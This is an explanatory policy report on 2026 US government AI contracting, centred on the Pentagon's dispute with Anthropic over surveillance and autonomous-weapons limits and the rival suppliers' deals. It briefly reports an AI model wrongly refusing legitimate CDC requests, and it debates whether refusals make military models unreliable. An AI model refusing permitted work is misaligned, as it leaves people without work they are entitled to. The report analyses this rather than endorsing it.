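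President Trump went further in June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company "possesses the capability" to disable or degrade an AI system the agencies depend on, or to prevent its use. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

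The order targets what a supplier is able to do, not only what its contract permits. A supplier that runs a model on its own cloud can always switch the model off, so on a literal reading the supplier fails the test even if it promises never to do so. Making a filter stricter might also count as a material modification that needs approval.

The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this ban, like a contract that refers to existing law, adds little where the law is unclear. The memorandum also gives nobody a right to sue. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The government argues that soldiers need tools that will work when they matter most, and that commanders, who remain accountable under the memorandum,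 should decide how to use them.

Purchasing for civilian agencies has moved in the other direction. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, a 2026 client note, traces GSA's clause to M-25-22, a White House budget office memorandum that told agencies to include certain terms in their AI contracts. GSA's first draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". According to Tillipman, it would also have stopped a model from refusing requests because of its supplier's "discretionary policies".

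Industry objected, and GSA published a much narrower version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- The government may use the model only for the purposes and work described in the contract.
- Suppliers may not train their models on government data.
- The clause doesn't apply to models inside common products such as word processors, or where the model is incidental to what the agency is buying.
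- Contractors must pass specific duties to whoever develops the model, runs it, adapts it or delivers it to the agency.
- A supplier gets written notice and a chance to fix a breach of the government's "unbiased AI" principles before it has to pay the cost of removing its system.

The limit on purpose could restrain surveillance even if the supplier didn't think to ban it. If an agency buys a model to answer letters about pensions, using it to profile citizens would fall outside the licence. The protection disappears if the agency describes its purpose as broadly as "data analysis". GSA took comments on this version until August.

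Congress can write rules for the Pentagon into the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The 2026 act requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The framework isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Congress also told intelligence agencies to draft template contract terms on data rights and on compatibility between suppliers' systems. But agencies don't have to use these terms (Toh, 2025, *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*).

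The 2027 act could do more, but Congress was still negotiating the text on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a version passed by the full House with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee.

In March Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would ban the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans (*Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force*, 2026). She told NOTUS that she expected it to go into the Senate Armed Services Committee's text (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). In June she voted against the committee's bill because of the war in Iran, though her office credited her with "first-ever guardrails on DoD AI use" (*Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the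 Armed Services Committee*, 2026). If the final act contains her surveillance ban, the ban will apply whichever company supplies the model.

Another part of the Senate bill would make the Pentagon favour technology from several suppliers, according to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*. This would make the military less dependent on one company, which is a sensible aim, but it would also weaken every supplier's bargaining position, because a customer that can switch quickly has little reason to accept limits it dislikes.

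### The European clauses

A network of EU public buyers supported by the European Commission has published voluntary model clauses that public bodies can attach to AI contracts. The 2025 version has a full set for systems that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk and a lighter set for other systems. Under the full set, the supplier must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and submit to audits. It must also help the buyer explain the system's decisions to the people they affect.

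The main difference from the American rules is that the European clauses mostly help a buyer find out what it has bought and make it safe for the public, while the Pentagon mostly wants freedom to use what it buys. A city buying software to detect benefit fraud could use these clauses to learn how the software reaches its decisions. The clauses would do little about the surveillance programme, though, because they mainly bind the supplier, and the AI Act exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

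### Is regulation by contract good enough?

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for surveillance and autonomous weapons. An agency and a company negotiate the rules without public debate, and can rewrite them just as easily. The rules bind only those two parties, so another company's contract may allow uses that theirs forbids. She argues that Congress and the courts should answer these questions instead.

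Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, similarly objects to terms that companies and officials negotiate in private. She notes that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. Private negotiation can leave out such protections because the people affected aren't represented, although Congress might not have protected foreigners either.

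The best reply is that contracts can be changed faster than laws. A supplier and a customer can change a term in days, whereas the assessment framework that Congress ordered in December 2025 will take a year and a half, during which developers will release many new models. Rosen concedes that even the Pentagon's internal directives are slow to update. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress writes detailed rules on autonomous weapons, it could make them expire after a year or two so that it has to revisit them. That would narrow the gap in speed, but the rules could lapse if Congress couldn't agree on replacements.

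Buyers can also demand more than the law requires. GSA's ban on training with government data is an example, and so are the European clauses when a public body adopts them for a low-risk system. But a buyer can also use a contract to demand fewer safeguards, as GSA did in its first draft. Contracts give the most protection when the party with more bargaining power wants that protection.

The objection about public debate is weaker for standard clauses than for one-off deals. GSA published two drafts, took comments on both and scheduled a public meeting. The comments made a difference. In April the Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which speaks for contractors, asked GSA to exempt incidental uses of AI, and the June draft did so. But a public process can still neglect the people a surveillance ban would protect, such as those whose location data an agency might buy. Unlike contractors,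 they don't have money at stake or lawyers to read the drafts.

Government policy may not last either. In 2024 the Biden White House told national security agencies which AI risks to guard against, but let them waive many of the safeguards. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded those instructions. A law is harder to reverse because Congress has to vote to change it.

Violations of a law would also be hard to detect on a classified network. A law's advantage is that inspectors general and congressional committees can demand records that a supplier never sees. But they also depend partly on contractors for information. Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* reports that in late 2026 Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress and to work with the White House on those requests. That could make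 it harder for a supplier to tell Congress about a use it considers illegal.

Caskey and Ozel's study of workplace injuries gives tentative evidence that government purchasing can make suppliers safer, but the governments it covers could consult injury records. For a purchasing clause to have a similar effect on AI companies, agencies would need comparable records of how models fail in use, and would have to be willing to buy a less capable model from a safer supplier.

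## What happened when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over two contract terms?

In 2026 the Pentagon gave up Claude, a model its own chief had praised, because Anthropic wouldn't let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted a contract clause allowing any lawful use. When Anthropic refused, the government ended the contract and also tried to shut the company out of federal work and defence supply chains.

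### From the first agreement to an ultimatum

The most detailed account of the negotiations is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Many of its facts come from sworn statements by Anthropic's staff, but the government mostly didn't dispute them.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic got a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

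Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon contained both limits throughout this period. It was otherwise looser than the policy for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, adds weapons development to the list.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. Starting in December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months. Lin found their emails consistently respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

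Michael later described two incidents that had worried him. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross either line. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software contractor. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic gave the court identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael didn't cite any attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon in February that the company had no objection to it.

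On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government some power to compel companies to supply it. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

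### The orders of February and March

President Trump announced the government's response on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Google, which supplies AI to the Pentagon and owns shares in Anthropic, to stop dealing with Anthropic.

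Hegseth also ordered a supply chain risk designation, a finding that bars a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts. On 3 March he signed two such designations under separate laws. One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, protects the Pentagon's national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers purchasing across the government, although Hegseth used it only for his own department. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

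Michael kept negotiating while this went on. On 2 March he wrote the memo that justified the § 3252 designation, calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They never reached a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued.

### Why two courts reached different results

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. Lin heard the case on § 3252 and the social media orders. Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case on the Supply Chain Security Act. Neither court was reviewing the other's decision.

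| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
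| Did it have to hear Anthropic first? | Yes | No, a hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September |

The rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently. Lin read § 3252 as a defence against covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the D.C. Circuit's majority, had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But he held that the other law depends on what a supplier does to its product, whatever its reasons.

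The courts were judging the same events, so the wording can't explain why they disagreed about free speech. Lin relied heavily on a memo in which Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. She also noted that the orders came the day after Amodei's public refusal. The majority concluded that the contract dispute had caused the exclusion. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority's main evidence was that the Pentagon had put up with Anthropic's safety advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published articles calling for limits on AI.

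The majority's evidence shows that Anthropic's general advocacy didn't trigger the orders. It is less convincing about the company's statements on this dispute, which were Lin's main concern. In his memo, Michael blames both the refusal and the publicity, and there is no obvious comparable case to show whether the Pentagon would have done the same to a company that refused quietly.

The judges also gave the government different amounts of leeway. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in his favour because national security was at stake. Lin thought even the greatest deference couldn't justify the § 3252 designation, because the government had given no concrete reason to suspect sabotage.

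She also found that the Pentagon had skipped safeguards that Congress or its own regulations required. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his six identical letters to congressional committees didn't discuss any. The regulations assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. In the other case, the majority accepted that Hegseth could reasonably choose a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

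Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. She argued that "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts, so it should cover only acts of the same kind. By the same reasoning, a ban on "cars, vans or other vehicles" probably doesn't cover prams. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. In May she had told the lawyers that the designation was "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

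On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers nearly every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360.

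Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. These cases are some evidence for his prediction, but their strength is hard to judge without knowing how many similar requests the court refused. The court had not yet announced a decision.

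Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but the D.C. Circuit's decision doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

### The Pentagon's best case

The Pentagon's first argument is that an elected government should decide how the military fights. Amodei accepted this in principle, but his two limits would have applied whoever the voters elected, and even in an emergency. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, a commander facing a swarm of drones might have needed a company's permission, within seconds, to let Claude respond. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but someone would still have had to decide on exceptions.

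The second argument is that a model that may refuse an order is unreliable in combat. In 2025 Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public-health agency. Lin gave this little weight because the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. But in combat, even a quick fix could come too late. If a model wrongly refused one in 10,000 military requests and received 50,000 a day, it would wrongly refuse five a day. Most of those refusals would only be a nuisance, but nobody could know in advance which one would matter.

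The government's account of this danger changed during the litigation. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic showed that it has no way to reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic could secretly train a restriction into a future version and that the Pentagon's tests might miss it. This argument is harder to dismiss, because testers can try only some of the situations a model will face. But it applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than other models, so its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

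A customer doesn't need proof of sabotage to choose a supplier it trusts more, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude. But the Pentagon struggled to explain why it needed to do more. Its lawyers said that ordinary purchasing rules wouldn't cover Claude as a component of other companies' products. This is a real difficulty, because the Pentagon may have no contract with Anthropic in such cases. Michael's memo didn't mention it, though, and Lin thought the existing rules on subcontractors could probably handle it.

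Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also weakens the government's case. Lin saw a contradiction in calling a company both essential to national security and a threat to it. The Pentagon could reply that a supplier it doesn't trust is dangerous because its product is essential. But if officials really feared that Anthropic would poison its models, forcing it to supply more of them would have made little sense.

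### Anthropic's best case

Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its two limits. For the limit on lethal autonomous warfare, it argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. The company that trained the model probably knows more than its customers about how the model fails, so a buyer should take this advice seriously even if it wants the final say.

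Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". Agencies could already buy location records, for example, but using them to follow millions of people would once have taken a huge staff. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The reliability argument for the limit on weapons should get weaker as models improve, and a fair contract would let the two sides review that limit as they improve. The argument about surveillance gets stronger, because a model that could track everyone in the country without error would threaten privacy more than one that often lost track of people.

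Anthropic's limits were weaker than the dispute might suggest, because the company couldn't see or block the Pentagon's prompts. The limits worked only if officials obeyed them or someone reported a breach. The Pentagon still fought hard over them, perhaps because contractors and military lawyers would probably have followed them even without enforcement, or because other suppliers might have asked for the same terms.

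The limits also allow deadly uses. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei about Claude's reported role in choosing targets and about a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that Amnesty International says killed 156 people, including 120 children. Amodei said that Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such use wouldn't have crossed the company's red lines. This is presumably because the limit applies only when no person makes the final decision.

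That answer is consistent with the contract but awkward for the argument from reliability. If an officer has only a minute to check each target a model suggests, many of the model's errors will get through. Anthropic can say that some human judgment is much better than none and that the military is responsible for using it properly. But if Anthropic doesn't think Claude is reliable enough to choose targets alone, it has reason to care how carefully people check the targets Claude suggests.

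### How a safeguard became evidence of risk

The D.C. Circuit's majority treated Claude's safety restrictions as evidence against Anthropic. Judge Katsas wrote that Anthropic, by its own admission, "encodes restrictions into Claude that prevent the model from performing tasks". He counted this as manipulating the product, so he considered the risk a "certainty", though he didn't doubt the company's "noble intentions".

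This reasoning fits poorly with the facts in the California case. The monitoring software in the ordinary version of Claude can sometimes intervene, but in Claude Gov it only records how risky each request looks, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, but the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might one day train them into the model.

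Leading developers all train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition seems to cover them all. According to National Law Review, it could also cover ordinary software, such as a subscription service that can cut off customers for not paying or an application that its maker can update. Before designating a supplier, a secretary must still find that the risk is significant and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But if almost every supplier meets the definition, the government can in practice choose which ones to designate, and it is most likely to choose a supplier it is already quarrelling with.

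A company that wants defence contracts now has a reason to train fewer refusals into its models, or to say less about them. Anthropic had described its restrictions openly, and the majority used that description as evidence against it. A company that had hidden the same restrictions would have given the Pentagon less evidence, even though hidden restrictions should be the main concern of a law against sabotage. Trump's June memorandum adds to this incentive by directing agencies to avoid suppliers able to disable or restrict their AI systems.

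The majority's approach has some merit, because a refusal and a fault can have the same effect on a soldier, and judges can examine what a product does more easily than what its maker intended. Army engineers also have good reason to ask about explosives, so a military version that doesn't refuse those questions may do no harm. But suppliers may also remove refusals that could have stopped an illegal order or a disastrous mistake.

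### What the refusal cost

The contract itself was worth very little to Anthropic. Its ceiling was $200 million, and the Pentagon might have spent less. If the Pentagon had spent the full amount evenly over two years, it would have paid about $75 million in nine months. That is about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which was more than $33 billion. About half of that revenue came in the third quarter, when Anthropic took in an average of $200 million in a little over a day.

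Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the government's orders could cost it far more than the contract was worth. It forecast that they could eliminate 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $3 billion, for example, would be 15 times the contract's maximum value. Anthropic made these forecasts while asking the court to block the orders, so it had a reason to choose high figures.

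Customers were nervous about the orders. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with questions, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The investment firm 1789 Capital, which is associated with Donald Trump Jr., dropped a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most of the forecast losses probably never happened, because Lin blocked the broadest orders on 26 March. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It referred to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).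 But it accepted that Anthropic couldn't recover its losses from the government even if the company won. By September the judges could point to reports that Anthropic's valuation had risen above $900 billion.

The exclusion from defence supply chains is the lasting harm to Anthropic, and the hardest to measure. Contractors may not use Claude to carry out Pentagon contracts, but it isn't clear whether this covers Claude's use in, say, an accounting tool that serves a contractor's whole business. National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. But Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon still hadn't posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

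Anthropic's willingness to lose money is better judged by what it risked than by what it eventually lost. When Amodei refused on 26 February, Hegseth had already threatened the designation, and nobody could know that a judge would block much of the punishment a month later. The refusal is therefore better evidence than the short pauses in training later that year that an AI company will risk a large loss for safety. But Anthropic was growing very fast and could afford to lose this customer. A company with weaker sales and a large bill for computing power might have had to sign.

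### What changed, and what nobody outside the military knows

The refusal led the Pentagon to change suppliers. In September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed them from Palantir's Maven Smart System. Other companies took over the work on terms they had negotiated with the Pentagon. The break may not have been complete, though. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

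The dispute also changed the law on what the government can do to a supplier. Unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court intervenes, the Pentagon can exclude a company that acts openly and in good faith. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A supplier with less money than Anthropic may give in without going to court, in which case the public won't hear about the disagreement.

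The dispute drew many more people into the debate over military AI. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Trade associations representing other government contractors also supported Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. Senator Slotkin introduced her surveillance bill within weeks of the orders.

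The refusal's effect on the military's use of AI is unknown. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon tried to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and it denies any interest in mass surveillance. Anthropic couldn't check, because it never saw the prompts. If the Pentagon had no such plans, the refusal may have prevented no harm. If it did, it may now be carrying them out with another company's model, and the public would probably find out only through a leak, an inspector's report or a lawsuit.

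## When one supplier refuses, do the others supply the same thing?

OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day the government cut Anthropic off. On 1 May the Pentagon announced deals with OpenAI and six other companies, and it soon added an eighth. Skeptics of refusals cite replacements like these, arguing that if the customer can buy the same thing from another supplier, a refusal changes little except who gets paid.

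This substitution argument depends on whether the new supplier provides the same thing. OpenAI says it has the same two limits as Anthropic and can enforce them better. If that is true, the Pentagon changed suppliers but still faces the same limits.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by a "social credit" system. It also quotes parts of the contract, which are narrower than the red lines.

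The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", with exceptions. The models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That policy, the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. The exception for high-stakes decisions similarly covers only those that already need a person's approval.

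The first version of the surveillance clause in OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by existing law. The deal drew criticism, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "definitely rushed". On 2 March, the two sides added stronger wording that bans intentional domestic surveillance, explicitly including deliberate tracking with personal data the Pentagon has bought. OpenAI also says that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

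The new wording would probably prohibit the surveillance programme in the earlier example, which used purchased phone-location records, even if a court would have found the programme legal. The clause still opens with "consistent with applicable laws", so the agency's lawyers could argue that the clause bans only what the law bans. But on that reading the sentence about purchased data would add almost nothing, and courts usually try to give every sentence in a contract some effect.

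OpenAI's claim that the contract locks in today's laws and policies is hard to confirm. In the published extracts, only the weapons directive is dated. The surveillance laws are cited only by name, and Congress has amended some of them many times. The unpublished text may specify which versions apply.

OpenAI also relies on safeguards outside the contract's list of exceptions. The model runs only in the cloud (OpenAI doesn't say whose), not on drones or other equipment in the field. OpenAI runs the filters and can update them. Some of its engineers and safety researchers have security clearance and stay "in the loop". OpenAI could also end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

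Running the model only in the cloud is a weaker safeguard against fully autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI says it rules them out because they would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but a model in a data centre could pick targets and send them to weapons over a network.

The engineers may not be much of a check either. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site got by suing the Pentagon. The engineers might notice misuse, but their job under OpenAI's amended contract is to help government staff install and use the system, including in combat commands. A section called "System Oversight" might explain who watches for breaches, but the Pentagon blacked out all of it.

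### Is that as strong as what Anthropic wanted?

| | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where the law allows it | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal attacks unless a person makes the decision | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
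| Other high-stakes decisions | Not part of the dispute | No automation where the same rules require a person's approval |
| If the law loosens | The limits stay the same | OpenAI says today's standards still apply |
| Who can block a request | Nobody at Anthropic, once the Pentagon has installed the model | OpenAI, through filters it runs |

OpenAI claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. The best argument for this is that Anthropic couldn't see or block the Pentagon's requests. A company that runs its own filters can block a request that breaks the contract, or at least find out about it. The 2 March wording also directly addresses purchased data, which was one of Anthropic's main worries.

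Critics read the same text differently. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that the deal ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. That reading is most convincing for weapons. If the Pentagon tested a drone swarm that used a model to choose and attack targets, and senior officials approved it under the directive, Anthropic's limit would forbid using Claude, but OpenAI's clause might allow its model.

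The two companies' limits therefore look fairly close on surveillance and far apart on weapons. OpenAI could make up some of the difference with its filters, since it claims full discretion over them and could block a use that the contract permits. It isn't clear how long the Pentagon would tolerate that, because President Trump told agencies in his June memorandum not to leave this kind of control with a supplier.

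The Pentagon also seems to have wanted fewer refusals from OpenAI's models. One of the released documents describes "OpenAI Mission Models" that have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, then took that back after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon now says the phrase isn't in any active contract with the company. The corresponding passage is blacked out in the 27 February version, so outsiders can't check what replaced it.

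Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get better terms. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that earlier in February, OpenAI had accepted "all lawful uses" for the GenAI.mil platform. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's ordinary safeguards but couldn't impose limits on how the military used it. By the end of the month, the Pentagon was losing its only frontier model on classified networks, and OpenAI got written exceptions. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's refusal having helped, but classified work is also more sensitive, so OpenAI might have asked for exceptions anyway.

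### The other suppliers

The Pentagon's AI office already had agreements with Anthropic's rivals Google, OpenAI and xAI, awarded in July 2025 with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's (CDAO, 2025). Google and xAI accepted the "all lawful use" clause for GenAI.mil before OpenAI did, and Albergotti reports that they also removed some restrictions from their models.

Google's classified deal followed in April 2026 and reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". TradingPedia's *Google reportedly secures classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026) quotes the terms from a report in The Information, but Reuters couldn't verify them. Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its filters if the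 government asks.

This is weaker than OpenAI's published wording. "Should not" reads more like advice than a ban, and the phrase about oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, which would make mass surveillance acceptable if a person were in charge of it. It is also unclear how much oversight is "appropriate". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said people can hardly review an AI's choices properly when it selects hundreds of targets in a short time (IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*).

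The deals announced on 1 May are with Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection. Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* also lists Oracle. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports that all the deals are for "lawful operational use" on classified networks and that the Pentagon didn't disclose what it would pay.

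Little else is public. One company's agreement calls for human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for respect for constitutional rights, according to an unnamed source in Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). The source didn't name the company. Microsoft and Amazon already did classified work, and it wasn't clear whether their new deals changed much. Nvidia and Reflection make models that customers can download and alter, so once the Pentagon has one, the supplier has no technical way to block any use of it.

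In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about safeguards in the contracts. The Pentagon kept adding suppliers, and on 31 August it put ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on GenAI.mil alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

### Google and Project Maven

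In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from military drones. The contract was small, reportedly worth at least $9 million, and ran out in 2019. About 4,000 employees had signed a letter of protest and around a dozen had resigned. Google also published AI principles that ruled out building weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms.

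The work continued without Google, and Palantir became the main contractor. Its Maven Smart System grew into the platform that later ran Claude. By 2025, the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract was about $1.3 billion, well over a hundred times the reported value of Google's contract.

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked government certifications for parts of the job. Microsoft won the contract in 2019, but Amazon sued over the award and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. A year later the Pentagon split the replacement contract between Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. Withdrawing had kept Google out for about four years, but Amazon's lawsuit did much more to delay the Pentagon's cloud.

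Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. When staff protested again in April 2026, over 700 signed an open letter against classified work (Android Authority, *Google is back in the defense business*, 2026), but Google still signed the Pentagon contract. The 2018 letter had far more signatures, although Google's parent company had fewer than half as many employees then. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, resigned in June and wrote that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't sign (Mint, *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*). At least two more DeepMind researchers left in October, including Sofia Liguori (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

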